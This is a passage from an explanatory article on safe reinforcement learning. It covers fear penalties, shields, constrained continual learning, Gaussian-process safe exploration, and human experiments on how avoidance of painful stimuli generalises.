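A penalty could make the agent prefer a worse policy. Theorem 1 in Lipton and colleagues' paper gives conditions under which this does not happen. The fear radius must be correct, the detector must make no mistakes, and the fear model must output exactly zero for every state outside the danger zone. The designer must also know that the best policy never comes within $k_r$ steps of a catastrophe. Under these conditions, the best policy never incurs the penalty, and the penalty cannot raise any other policy's return, so the best policy remains the best.

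A trained network is unlikely to output exact zeros, but the same comparison also limits how much reward an agent can lose with an imperfect one. Suppose the best policy spends at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its turns in states where $F$ is above zero. Since $F$ never exceeds 1, the penalty lowers that policy's average reward per turn by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. The policy that scores highest with the penalty must score at least as well as the best policy does with it, and removing the penalty cannot lower its score. The agent therefore loses at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ per turn. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the bound is 0.4 for the fear factor of 40 in Adventure Seeker, where the reward per turn never exceeds 1, and 0.005 for the fear factor of 0.5 in the Atari games.

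Neither result says how many catastrophes the agent needs before its fear model is any good. An appendix to the paper does bound the model's average error, with high probability, by

$$3200\,\frac{\mathcal{VC}(\mathcal{F}) + \log(1/\delta)}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of samples, $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the bound fails, and $\mathcal{VC}(\mathcal{F})$ measures how flexible the class of possible fear models is. For a modest flexibility of 10 and a $\delta$ of 5%, the bound drops to 1% only after about 4 million samples. Worst-case bounds like this one are usually pessimistic. But it covers only the states that the agent visited under its previous policy. When the fear model changes, the agent goes to different places, and the appendix adds a further error term for this shift. A shift in the states the agent visits was also what made the DQN forget.

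### Results in five games

Lipton and colleagues compared DQNs with and without intrinsic fear in Adventure Seeker, Cart-Pole and three Atari games. In Cart-Pole, a classic test problem, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The Atari games were Seaquest, where the player shoots fish underwater and must surface for oxygen; Asteroids, where the player flies a spaceship among rocks; and Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road.

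| Game | Labelled as a catastrophe | Fear radius | Result with intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | falling off the hill | 5 | no falls after at most 14 runs |
| Cart-Pole | dropping the pole or leaving the screen | 20 | far better than the DQN |
| Seaquest | losing a life | 5 | higher score, similar rate of lost lives |
| Asteroids | losing a life | 5 | much better than the DQN |
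| Freeway | losing a life | 5 | learned to score, while the DQN never did |

A perfect Cart-Pole policy would never drop the pole, but the ordinary DQN settled at a constant rate of catastrophes per turn. Results depended heavily on the fear radius. With the short radius that Lipton and colleagues tried first, some agents survived for millions of turns while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model signaled danger exactly five moves before the catastrophe, when it was already too late to save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, which may have helped the agent correct course earlier. Lipton and colleagues then widened the radius to 20 and phased in the penalty over a million steps.

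A higher score is poor evidence that an agent has become safer. In Seaquest, the agent with intrinsic fear scored much higher than the ordinary DQN but lost lives at about the same rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a way of playing that trades lives for points. This seems plausible to me, because with a fear factor of 0.5, the agent loses only half a point of reward even in a state where the fear model predicts certain death.

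Intrinsic fear also treats the states a few steps before a catastrophe as dangerous. It measures nearness in steps rather than in appearance, but the fear model is a neural network, so it will also react to new states that resemble those in its danger buffer. Lipton and colleagues compare the method to a parent who scolds a child for running around with a knife, so that the child learns without stabbing anyone. Unlike the child, the agent has to experience catastrophes to learn, because every state in its danger buffer comes from one of its own. Later work instead trains a fear penalty on supplied examples.

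### A penalty too large to be worth it

Forgetting can also make a penalty ineffective, even when the penalty is larger than anything the agent could gain. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) defined a catastrophe for each of three Atari games: moving the paddle into a strip near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner.

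For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched the agent and blocked every catastrophic action. After that, one version of the agent was no longer blocked but received a penalty for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded the most reward an agent could earn in an episode, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. The algorithm for Space Invaders limited all rewards to between −1 and +1, which ruled out such a large penalty. The penalised agent caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent without oversight, which caused more than 10,000 in each game. But its catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games.

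To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a Pong agent attempted catastrophic moves while an automatic blocker was still intercepting them. The agent samples its actions from its policy, so it might occasionally pick a bad one by chance, or it might be forgetting to avoid them. They tested the first explanation by making the agent always take its most probable action, and the second by setting the learning rate to zero, which freezes the policy.

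| Learning | Choice of action | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| continues | random, by policy | 0.012 |
| continues | always the most probable | 0.079 |
| frozen | random, by policy | 0.003 |
| frozen | always the most probable | 0 |

Freezing the policy reduced the rate of catastrophic actions from one attempt in about 80 episodes to one in about 330, or to none if the agent also stopped choosing at random. Removing the randomness while the agent kept learning raised the rate, probably because a deterministic agent takes the catastrophic action every time learning briefly makes it the most probable one. Saunders and colleagues also found that, after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability its policy gave to the catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten.

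Pong never changes, so the designer can stop training once the agent plays well. But the robot with the bent wheel has to keep learning, because its old policy no longer fits its body.

### Writing the mistakes down

An agent can protect a lesson from later training by storing it outside the network. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) keeps a table of every state and action that has led to a catastrophe, and forbids the agent to take that action in that state again. Researchers call such a filter on an agent's actions a *shield*. If a policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the table forbids the first, the shield rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. If the table forbids all three, the agent follows a default policy instead.

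In the pit example, this shield would reduce the 180 falls to 20, one for each pit. The table also remains usable after the agent that filled it in is destroyed. A fleet of robots can share one table, so that after one robot is destroyed in a pit, the shield keeps all the others out of that pit.

Shperberg and colleagues tested the idea in LavaGrid, a grid that the agent must cross to reach a goal. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and −1,000 for stepping into lava. About 94% of episodes contain no lava, but the lava can be arranged in about $2 \times 10^{25}$ ways, most of them extremely rare. The researchers hid the lava from the agent and gave it only a code for the current arrangement, so that it would have to learn about each hazard separately.

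They added the shield to PPO, a standard algorithm that trains a network to choose actions directly, and compared it with ordinary PPO and several algorithms designed for safety. Over five runs, only the shielded agent converged to the best policy, and it never repeated a mistake. Every other algorithm repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 episodes. One of the safety algorithms made fewer mistakes than the shielded agent, but only because it hardly ever moved. Ordinary PPO also mostly stopped moving, probably because it had repeatedly met the same heavy penalties. When ten agents shared one shield, they reached the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate shields.

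These results depend on three strong assumptions, which Shperberg and colleagues acknowledge. The environment must consist of distinct states, because a table does not work for continuous readings or camera images. The table must fit in memory. The agent must also be told which action was the mistake, which is often hard to determine. For example, if a car can no longer avoid a crash after a certain point, forbidding the last action before the impact does not help, because the mistake came earlier. A simulator or an accident investigation might identify that earlier mistake.

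A trained classifier could replace the table and would generalise to mistakes that haven't been made yet. But it might also forbid safe actions or allow an old mistake to be repeated, which the table prevents. Shperberg and colleagues suggest using a table for known mistakes and a classifier for the rest, but they tested only the table.

### Keeping a policy safe while it changes

Algorithms designed for safety also forget. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, trained a simulated two-legged runner with a speed limit and removed or restored one of its legs every million training steps. Constrained policy optimisation, a safety algorithm, reduced speed-limit violations from about 7,400 per task with ordinary PPO to about 500. But when the runner returned to an earlier body, it had lost 59% of the reward it had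 gained by learning, compared with 24% for PPO. These percentages measure lost skill rather than lost caution, and a runner that has lost its skill will rarely go fast enough to break the limit.

Coursey and colleagues then combined a penalty for violations with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a common method for reducing forgetting. EWC estimates how important each weight was for an earlier task and penalises changes to the important ones. The combination had the fewest violations on the runner, about 390, and lost only 18% of the gain in reward. EWC without the penalty still had about 6,400 violations, since it preserves whatever the agent has learned, including its speeding. On a harder task, in which a robot arm had to work around a coffee mug without tipping it, the combination succeeded only 14% of the time, compared with 89% for PPO.

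According to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whether an agent forgets less when its new task resembles the old one is an open problem, and researchers have not yet quantified this relationship for reinforcement learning.

A stronger guarantee is possible in small environments. In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) start with a policy already safe on one task and a function that labels every unsafe action in every state. They calculate how far each network weight can move up or down before the policy might prefer an unsafe action. Training on a new task can use any ordinary gradient method, but after each step the algorithm moves any weight that has crossed a limit back to that limit.

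The calculation needs a condition that holds for every network in the box. If a state has three safe actions and one unsafe one, the network only needs to give the safe actions more than 3/4 of the total probability. The best safe action then has more than 1/4 and the unsafe one has less, so an agent that takes its most probable action chooses safely. With $M$ safe actions, the threshold is $M/(1+M)$. The method checks a whole box by tracking the range of possible weights through the network layer by layer, which gives a lower limit on the total probability of the safe actions in each state that also has an unsafe one. Anisimov and colleagues prove that if this limit stays above the threshold for the largest $M$ in any of these states, the policy remains safe on the old task after every update.

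They tested this on Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice. The holes are in different places in the second task. The table gives averages over ten runs on the 4 × 4 grid. A critical state is a state with at least one unsafe action.

| Training on the second lake | Critical states still safe on the first lake | Episodes without an unsafe step on the first lake | Success on the second lake |
|---|---|---|---|
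| ordinary fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary fine-tuning changed the agent's choice in only about one in eight critical states, but one wrong choice on its path is enough to make it fall through the ice. In a second game, where the agent collects apples and must avoid poisoned ones, fine-tuning and EWC also led to unsafe choices in 7% of the critical states. None of those states lay on the agent's usual path, so it never picked up a poisoned apple in the tests. SafeAdapt preserves the agent's avoidance of hazards but not its skill at the first task, and the agent lost about half of its reward on that task under every method.

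On larger grids, the restriction starts to reduce success on the second task. On an 8 × 8 lake, SafeAdapt succeeded on that task 88% of the time, while fine-tuning and EWC succeeded every time. SafeAdapt's policy remained safe on the first lake, where the fine-tuned agent took an unsafe step in every episode. The EWC agent avoided unsafe steps there in about 12% of episodes but never reached the goal. Anisimov and colleagues note that the box may not contain a good policy for the new task. Their method for calculating the limits also becomes less precise in larger networks, which can make the box smaller than necessary.

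The guarantee covers only agents that always take their most probable action, in environments with a finite number of states. The designer must also be able to label every unsafe action in advance, for instance with a rule that forbids moving towards an adjacent hole. The agent can learn about these hazards without falling, but the guarantee doesn't cover the holes in the second lake, and the agent can still fall into them while it learns where they are.

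## How people avoid stimuli that resemble a painful one

People who have been hurt by one thing often avoid similar things without needing a second injury, unlike the agent on the second frozen lake. Psychologists can measure how far this avoidance spreads. Norbury, Robbins and Seymour (2018) measured this in *Value generalization in human avoidance learning*, using a task simple enough for a modified form of Q-learning to predict people's choices.

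### Flowers, shocks and an escape button

Participants saw a series of flower-like shapes that differed only in how spiky they were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shapes at 0.25 and 0.75 were dangerous, and a participant who did nothing when one appeared got a painful electric shock 80% of the time. A shape somewhere between them, closer to one than to the other, was always safe. Pressing an escape button prevented the shock, but every five presses added one shock at the end of the block, so pressing was worthwhile only if the chance of a shock was above 20%.

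In each of five blocks, participants saw both dangerous shapes and the safe shape ten times each. They also saw four test shapes, one on either side of each dangerous shape. The test shapes never came with a shock, but each appeared only twice per block, so participants had little opportunity to learn that it was harmless.

Norbury and colleagues ran the task with two groups. Twenty-six people did it in a brain scanner, and 482 did it online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. The online group lost 10 cents from a $6 stake instead of getting a shock.

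### Mistaking a shape or judging it

Someone might press the button when shown a harmless test shape because they mistake it for the dangerous one. They might also recognise that the shape is different but expect similar shapes to have similar effects. Only the second case is generalisation of danger. The first is an error of perception, like that of a robot with a blurred camera.

To control for such errors, Norbury and colleagues tested how well people in the laboratory group could tell these shapes apart, the day before the main task. Participants saw one shape, waited four seconds, saw another, and said whether the two were the same. They received a shock for every five wrong answers, so they made these judgements under the same threat as in the main task. The researchers then calculated the difference in spikiness that each person noticed 75% of the time, and placed that person's test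 shapes exactly that far from the dangerous ones. This difference averaged 0.07 across the group. The online group all saw the same test shapes, which the researchers had chosen based on a pilot study.

The laboratory group pressed the button for 22% of test shapes, about 82% of dangerous shapes and 4% of safe ones. The result for test shapes looks like people simply confusing the shapes. If they mistook a test shape for its dangerous neighbour a quarter of the time and otherwise treated it as safe, they would press for about 24% of test shapes.

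Because the average could not settle the question, Norbury and colleagues fitted three models to the individual choices. In each model, every shape has a value for not pressing, which starts to fall when a shock follows. The learning rate rises after surprising outcomes. To represent confusion, all three models calculate the value of a test shape as 75% its own value and 25% that of the dangerous shape next to it. The simplest model has no other link between shapes. The other two also let each outcome change the values of all the shapes:

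$$V_j \leftarrow V_j + \kappa\alpha_t\,(R_t - V_i)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\rho_i-\rho_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $i$ is the shape on the screen, $j$ is the shape whose value changes, and $\rho$ is spikiness. The outcome $R_t$ is −1 for a shock or loss and 0 otherwise, and $\kappa\alpha_t$ is the learning rate. This is the Q-learning update without future rewards, multiplied by a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve that equals 1 for the shape on the screen and falls towards 0 as shapes become less similar to it. The curve's width $\sigma$ determines how far learning about one shape spreads to others. One model uses the same width for all outcomes, and the other uses separate widths for harmful and harmless ones.

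The model with separate widths fitted best in both groups. The probability that it was the most common of the three models among people like those tested was 82% for the laboratory group and almost 100% for the online group. It correctly classified about 87% of choices in the laboratory group and about 85% in the online group. Brain scans gave some independent support, because activity in the anterior insula and part of the striatum varied with the part of the predicted danger that confusion could not explain.

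### Harm spreads further than safety

The table compares the two groups. The rates for dangerous and safe shapes follow from the published differences between shapes.

| | Laboratory (shocks) | Online (lost money) |
|---|---|---|
| Presses for dangerous shapes | 82% | 83% |
| Presses for test shapes | 22% | 63% |
| Presses for the safe shape | 4% | 28% |
| Expected harm from test shapes, out of 100 | 30 | 63 |
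| Width after a harmful outcome | 0.752 | 0.695 |
| Width after a harmless outcome | 0.028 | 0.057 |

After a shock, the width is 0.752, which is very large on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the formula, a shock at one dangerous shape changes the value of the test shape beside it 99.6% as much as the dangerous shape's own value. The value of the other dangerous shape, half the scale away, changes 80% as much. After a harmless outcome, the width is 0.028, and the value of the neighbouring test shape changes only 4% as much.

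This difference matters because a dangerous shape sometimes has a harmless outcome. Suppose a participant never presses the button and has correctly learned a value of −0.8 for a dangerous shape. In five typical trials, four shocks each produce an error of −0.2 and one harmless outcome produces an error of +0.8. At a constant learning rate, these errors cancel out. But the test shape beside it gets almost the full effect of the four shocks and very little of the effect of the harmless outcome, so its value keeps falling. Only a harmless experience with the test shape itself can raise its value much. A participant who presses the button whenever the test shape appears never has that experience, like the agent that detours around harmless tiles.

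The widths don't explain why the online group pressed for test shapes almost three times as often, since its width for harm was slightly smaller. Norbury and colleagues suggest that the shapes may have been harder to tell apart at home, where the researchers could not control the distance from the screen or the size of the window. People online may also have paid less attention, and they risked losing 10 cents rather than getting a shock. The online group's fitted bias against pressing was lower, at 0.32 compared with 0.42.

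Inattention or a readiness to press would also explain the 28% of presses for the safe shape. The researchers also excluded 62 online volunteers who had pressed for fewer than half of the dangerous shapes, which may have raised the average. The laboratory result is therefore better evidence of how people respond to shapes they can usually distinguish.

The online group also filled in psychological questionnaires. Norbury and colleagues estimated that the width for harmful outcomes increased by about 11% for each standard deviation of trait anxiety, a lasting tendency to feel anxious. More apathetic people had smaller widths. Neither trait was significantly linked to the width for harmless outcomes, so more anxious participants generalised more broadly from losses but not more narrowly from safe outcomes. The study measured anxiety and generalisation at about the same time, so it can't establish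 whether wide generalisation leads to anxiety or the reverse.

### When a false alarm is worth its cost

Wide avoidance wastes effort on harmless things, but it can still pay if a missed hazard costs much more than a false alarm. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gives a simple condition. Suppose a response protects completely and costs $C_R$, whether or not there is any danger. Without the response, danger costs $C_D$ and is present with probability $p_D$, so the expected cost is $p_D C_D$. Responding is the better choice when this exceeds $C_R$, which means

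$$p_D > \frac{C_R}{C_D}.$$

In Nesse's example, a person hears a noise that might be a lion. The person would use 100 calories running away and lose 10,000 in an attack, so they should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. This rule is right even though about 99% of escapes from noises just above that threshold are false alarms. False alarms are less frequent for louder or clearer noises. If running away prevented only half of the attacks, the threshold would double to 2%.

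The ratio in the flower task is 0.2. Each block contains ten trials with a given dangerous shape and four with its two harmless neighbours. Someone who couldn't tell these three shapes apart would face the dangerous one 71% of the time and a shock 57% of the time, so they should always press. In the pit example, a detour carries a penalty of 1 compared with crossing a harmless tile, and falling into a pit carries a penalty of 12, so the ratio is 1/12. Two thirds of the dark patches are pits, so the agent should avoid all dark patches until it can tell pits from harmless tiles.

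The inequality also gives the distance at which avoidance should stop. Suppose the chance of harm is 80% at a known hazard and falls with distance $d$ along a Gaussian curve of width $\sigma$. It is then worth avoiding everything closer than

$$d = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(0.8\,\frac{C_D}{C_R}\right)}.$$

This distance is about 1.7 widths in the flower task and about 3.0 in the lion example. The harm in the lion example is twenty times worse relative to the response, but the distance doesn't even double because the curve falls so steeply at its edges. The distance would grow faster if the chance of harm fell more gradually.

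But the inequality is a reason to act on a small probability of danger, which an agent can do without overestimating that probability. The models in Norbury and colleagues already include the penalty for pressing in the choice rule, while the Gaussian width affects the estimated value itself. An agent that both exaggerates the danger and acts at a low threshold counts the harm of a miss twice. The experiment wasn't designed to test whether the large width is beneficial, since every test shape was harmless.

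Too little caution can also be harmful outside the laboratory. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* cites epidemiological evidence that people with a low tendency to anxiety have worse long-term survival than people with a moderate one, partly because they have more accidents.

### Newer experiments

In *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, Verra, Spitzer and colleagues (2026) used the flower-like shapes again, with 140 people and a clearer way to separate confusion between shapes from transferred value. Participants first learned that a shape in the middle of the scale came with a scream in 25%, 50% or 75% of trials. They then rated the chance of a scream for that shape and for four shapes on either side of it, without hearing any more screams. The researchers adjusted the spacing for each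 person so that they could tell neighbouring shapes apart 60% or 80% of the time.

Confusion and transfer can produce the same average curve, but they predict different individual ratings. Someone who confuses the shapes should rate a test shape as fully dangerous on some trials and harmless on others, while someone who transfers value should give it an intermediate rating each time. The transfer model fitted about 85% of the rating curves better. The confusion model fitted the other 15% better, and those ratings did cluster at the two extremes. Transferred value was also the main explanation in Norbury and colleagues' study. Verra and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction to rate the chance of a scream may have encouraged people to reason about value.

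The Gaussian curve did less well. Among the curves that the transfer model fitted best, 63% kept rising towards one end of the scale, so people expected the spikiest or roundest shape to be more dangerous than the one that had come with screams. About three quarters of the people who mostly gave such ratings said afterwards that they had worried about an even more dangerous flower, compared with about a fifth of the others.

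Someone scalded by bathwater at 60 °C should expect 70 °C to be worse and 50 °C to be milder, but a Gaussian curve centred on 60 °C gives both temperatures the same value. Predicting harm in such cases requires the direction of the difference from the known hazard as well as its size.

The link with anxiety was also weaker than in the earlier study. Verra and colleagues found no overall relation between trait anxiety and how widely people generalised. In more anxious people, the transfer model fit slightly better relative to the confusion model, but the correlation was only about 0.1. Their study is not a direct replication, because participants rated danger instead of avoiding it and did not learn about a safe shape beforehand.

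People also avoid harmless lookalikes when doing so has a downside. In Berg, Emich and colleagues (2026), *Anxiety sensitivity and intolerance of uncertainty track distinct neurobehavioral dimensions of avoidance*, participants chose a road for a farmer in a computer game. The short road made a successful harvest more likely but brought a shock if a certain ring, such as the largest, was on the screen. The long road was always safe. Participants took the long road most often for the dangerous ring and less often as the rings became less like it, but they still sometimes took it for rings that had never come with a shock.

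The researchers compared 58 people with anxiety-related disorders with 77 healthy people. Avoidance generalised more in the patients, partly because they avoided the dangerous ring less. Their avoidance also fell more slowly across the harmless rings. They therefore distinguished less between danger and safety, which is worse than just being more cautious. Two traits common in these disorders, fear of anxious sensations and dislike of uncertainty, did not predict how far avoidance spread.

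### Dangers of the same category

All these experiments vary appearance, but people also infer danger from categories. According to the review *Excessive generalization of pain-related avoidance behavior*, fear of a painful movement can spread to other movements with the same function or from the same activity, such as gardening. In everyday life, the effect of category is hard to separate from that of physical similarity, because movements in the same category often feel alike.

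Glogan, Gatzounis and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization of pain-related avoidance behavior based on de novo categorical knowledge*, separated the two by teaching people new categories. Their 65 participants moved a robotic arm to a target through one of six arches, three to the right of centre and three to the left. On each side, one arch lay on a short path, one on a middle path and one on a long path. The experiment had three stages:

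1. Participants learned which right-hand movement matched which left-hand movement. One group learned to match short with short and long with long. The other group learned to match short with long and long with short. Everyone had to get 21 matches right in a row with feedback and then 12 without.
2. Only the right-hand arches were open. The short movement brought a painful shock 80% of the time, the middle one 40% of the time, and the long one never. Both groups learned to take longer paths.
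3. Only the left-hand arches were open, and there were no more shocks. The researchers measured how far participants strayed from the shortest path.

The group that had matched short with short kept taking longer paths on the left, and the other group did so much less, a difference of 1.33 standard deviations. The first group also expected more pain from the short left-hand movement, while the second expected more from the long one, although neither movement had hurt anyone. A similarity measure that used only the length or direction of the movements would have predicted the same behaviour in both groups, because pain had followed the same rules for both.

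Glogan and colleagues point out that the second group may have taken the short path because it was easiest, and they did move faster. But ease doesn't explain why these people also feared the long path more, so their fear ratings make the category explanation more convincing. Avoidance also required little more than a slightly longer movement, and earlier studies with the same robot found less generalisation when longer paths required more force. During the matching stage, the screen displayed "Is equal to" between the two movements. This is close to telling people that the movements have the same effects, so the experiment demonstrates how readily people use a category they are given, more than how they form their own.

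Even so, teaching in the arm experiment changed which movements counted as similar before any of them hurt. The Gaussian model doesn't allow for this, because it places every shape on a fixed scale and experience changes only the values. Such teaching could help an agent connect bleach with drain cleaner, but it could equally make the agent fear a harmless movement that somebody had put in the wrong category.

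Familiar categories also guide avoidance when avoiding means giving up a reward. In Kesim, Pittig and Wong (2024), *The effect of typicality training on costly safety behavior generalization*, pictures from one animal category came with a loud burst of noise and pictures from another did not. Participants used a slider to choose how much to avoid, which reduced both the risk of noise and a hypothetical monetary reward. Choosing 60% avoidance, for example, left a 40% risk of noise and 40% of the reward.

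Some participants learned from typical animals, such as cows and bears among the mammals, and others from atypical ones, such as bats and platypuses. Those who learned from atypical animals distinguished more strongly between new animals from the dangerous category and new animals from the safe one. The researchers had expected typical examples to produce wider avoidance of the category, because they make it more obvious what the dangerous animals have in common.

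The design may explain this. Each group then saw new animals from the dangerous category that were of the opposite kind to those it had learned from. People who had learned from bats saw cows, which are easier to recognise as mammals. More anxious participants distinguished less between the categories, mainly because they also paid to avoid new animals from the safe category.

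## Estimating the risk of unvisited states from visited ones

In the flower experiments, one painful outcome changed what people expected from similar shapes. An algorithm can make the same inference if its designer specifies how to measure similarity and how far to generalize from each observation. It can start from known hazards, from states that a trusted controller has visited, or from measurements of how safe the visited states are.

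### Scoring new states against known risky ones

In *Safe reinforcement learning using risk mapping by similarity*, Serrano, Morales and Hernandez-Leal (2019) start from the premise that similar states might carry a similar risk, of the kind that can end in a catastrophic state. Their algorithm, risk mapping by similarity (RMS), works in environments with discrete states. When the agent discovers a new state, RMS infers its risk from how similar it is to the risky states the agent already knows. RMS produces a reward-shaping signal, an extra term in the reward, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then use in learning to choose actions.

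The office robot example, with made-up numbers, shows how such a signal can prevent an accident. Suppose the robot has shorted out the white socket, so facing it with a wet mop is a known risky state. Facing the brass socket has a similarity of 0.8 to that state, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the designer subtracts 50 times the similarity from the reward. When the robot first arrives at the brass socket, nothing breaks, but it receives −1 for the move and −40 for the resemblance. With a step size of 0.5, the value of the approach falls from 0 to −20.5, so the robot will go another way next time.

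The signal arrives only when the robot reaches the new state. This is early enough if the harm lies a step or two further on, as it does here, but if entering the state is the harm, a tabular agent receives the warning together with the damage. A shaped reward also only discourages risky states, so a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it, as may have happened with intrinsic fear in Seaquest. The robot would avoid the blank white plate just as firmly if the measure gave it 0.8 too. Serrano and colleagues state that RMS generalises as long as similar states carry similar risk.

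### Handing over when no stored case is near

An agent that has never met a hazard has nothing for RMS to compare new states with. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by inferring risk from distance to familiar states. Their algorithm, PI-SRL, needs a baseline behaviour, which is a controller that performs the task safely but not very well. It keeps a memory of cases, each consisting of a state, the action to take there and an estimated value. The risk of a state $s$ depends only on its Euclidean (straight-line) distance $d$ to the nearest stored state:

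$$\text{risk}(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min_j d(s,s_j) < \theta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

García and Fernández set the threshold $\theta$ to the average distance between successive states when the baseline is in control. Learning has two stages:

1. The agent imitates the baseline. It starts with an empty memory. In a state with risk 1, the baseline chooses the action and the algorithm stores the state and action as a new case. In a state with risk 0, the agent repeats the action of the nearest case.
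2. The agent tries to improve. It adds small random changes to the stored actions and keeps changes that work better than expected, but only from episodes that score close to the best so far. If a change takes it into a state with risk 1, the baseline takes over until the agent is back among familiar states.

The threshold matters even in the imitation stage. In a helicopter simulation, García and Fernández first stored every state and action from 100 episodes (600,000 cases) and always copied the action from the nearest case. The helicopter kept crashing. Each copied action was slightly wrong, and the errors added up until the helicopter reached states far from any stored case, where the nearest case was a poor guide. With the threshold and the baseline, the helicopter flew without crashing, using a memory limited to about 50,000 cases.

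The clearest counts for the improvement stage come from a parking task and are averages over ten runs. A simulated car moves at constant speed and must steer around an obstacle into a garage. The standard deviation of the random changes, $\sigma$, controls how much the car explores.

| $\sigma$ | Collisions in 500 trials | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no better than the imitated behaviour |
| 0.0009 | 0 | slightly better |
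| 0.09 | 78.8 | highest |
| 0.9 | many more | lower than at 0.09 |

At $\sigma = 0.09$, the car earned about 6.1 points per trial, compared with 4.75 for the baseline, and hit something in roughly one trial in six. It also found a shorter route on the other side of the obstacle, which it did not find at the cautious settings. Handing over to the baseline evidently doesn't prevent every collision. The car can be too close to a wall by the time it leaves familiar states, and the baseline isn't guaranteed to keep it from crashing.

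The distance rule also fails if the world changes while the states look the same. After the car had built its memory, García and Fernández tripled the random noise in the steering and set $\sigma$ to 0, so the car no longer explored. It then collided repeatedly. Its memory recorded which states had been safe under the old steering.

The PI-SRL experiments compared it with a method by Geibel and Wysotzki that estimates each state's risk from actual failures. That method took about 3,000 episodes to learn the risks in the helicopter task and about 6,000 in a pole-balancing task. In a business simulation, where failure meant bankruptcy, it never had enough bankruptcies to learn them. PI-SRL had no bankruptcies or helicopter crashes at its low and medium settings. Both methods started from the same safe cases, but PI-SRL could also use the baseline policy throughout, so the distance rule cannot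 explain all of the difference.

### A kernel and a lower bound

The risk in PI-SRL jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, however safe or dangerous the nearest stored state was. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) uses a graded estimate instead. In its algorithm, SafeMDP, every state has a safety value $r(s)$, which the agent can measure with some noise by visiting the state. A state is safe if $r(s)$ is at least a threshold $h$. The agent knows where each action leads and starts in a small set of states known to be safe, but it does not know $r$ anywhere else.

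The similarity measure is a *kernel*, a function $k(s,s')$ that specifies how closely the safety values of two states should agree. A common choice is the Gaussian curve from the flower experiments. A *Gaussian process* combines the kernel with the measurements so far to give every state an estimated safety value $\mu(s)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(s)$:

$$\mu(s) = \mathbf{k}^{\top}(\mathbf{K} + vI)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma^2(s) = k(s,s) - \mathbf{k}^{\top}(\mathbf{K} + vI)^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

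Here $\mathbf{y}$ lists the measurements, $\mathbf{k}$ lists the similarity of $s$ to each measured state, $\mathbf{K}$ contains the similarities among the measured states, and $v$ is the variance of the measurement noise. The agent then uses only the lower end of the confidence interval $\mu(s) \pm \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(s)$.

Suppose a rover moves on a grid of one-metre squares, and a square is safe if its value is at least 0. The rover has measured the squares just west and just south of an unmeasured square, and their values were 1.2 and 0.8. Before any measurement, the model's prediction for each square has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The noise variance is 0.01, and $\beta$ is 2. The Gaussian kernel gives a similarity of 0.9 for squares one metre apart, and therefore 0.81 for the two measured squares, which are diagonal neighbours.

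The two measured squares are equally close to the unmeasured one, so they get the same weight, 0.9 / (1.01 + 0.81) = 0.495. The estimate is 0.495 × (1.2 + 0.8) = 0.99. The variance is 1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.495 = 0.11, so the standard deviation is 0.33. The lower bound is 0.99 − 1.41 × 0.33 = 0.52. This is above 0, so the rover may treat the square as safe without having visited it.

This result depends on the designer's assumption about how quickly safety can vary. If the kernel gave a similarity of only 0.5 at one metre, the same measurements would produce an estimate of 0.79, a standard deviation of 0.78 and a lower bound of −0.30, so the rover would have to stay out.

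The lower bound also falls both near danger and far from any measurement. With the original kernel, it is −0.27 for a square next to two readings of 0.2, because the estimate there is low, and −1.41 for a square far from every measurement, because the uncertainty there is high.

### A safe square with no way back

A state can be safe in itself and still trap the agent. For example, a rover may roll down a sandy bank undamaged and then be unable to climb out. SafeMDP therefore also requires that the agent can reach a state in one step from the states already cleared, and can return to those states by a route that passes only through states established as safe.

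The agent looks for permitted states where a good reading would let it clear at least one new state. Turchetta and colleagues call these states expanders. The agent then measures the expander it is most uncertain about.

They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never enters an unsafe state and, after a finite number of measurements, has found every state that it could safely reach and return from, up to a chosen accuracy. This is consistent with the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, whose agent must keep falling into pits because the next fall might be the exception. Their agent has to do well in every computable environment, while the proof for SafeMDP assumes that safety varies smoothly and that the designer knows a limit on how fast it varies. These assumptions rule out nearly all such exceptions in advance.

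The method also needs a safety value that the agent can measure while it is still safe and that gets worse as the agent gets closer to danger. Slope and temperature are examples. Mopping near a wall socket provides no such measurement, because the reading there is the same as anywhere else on the floor.

### A rover on Martian terrain

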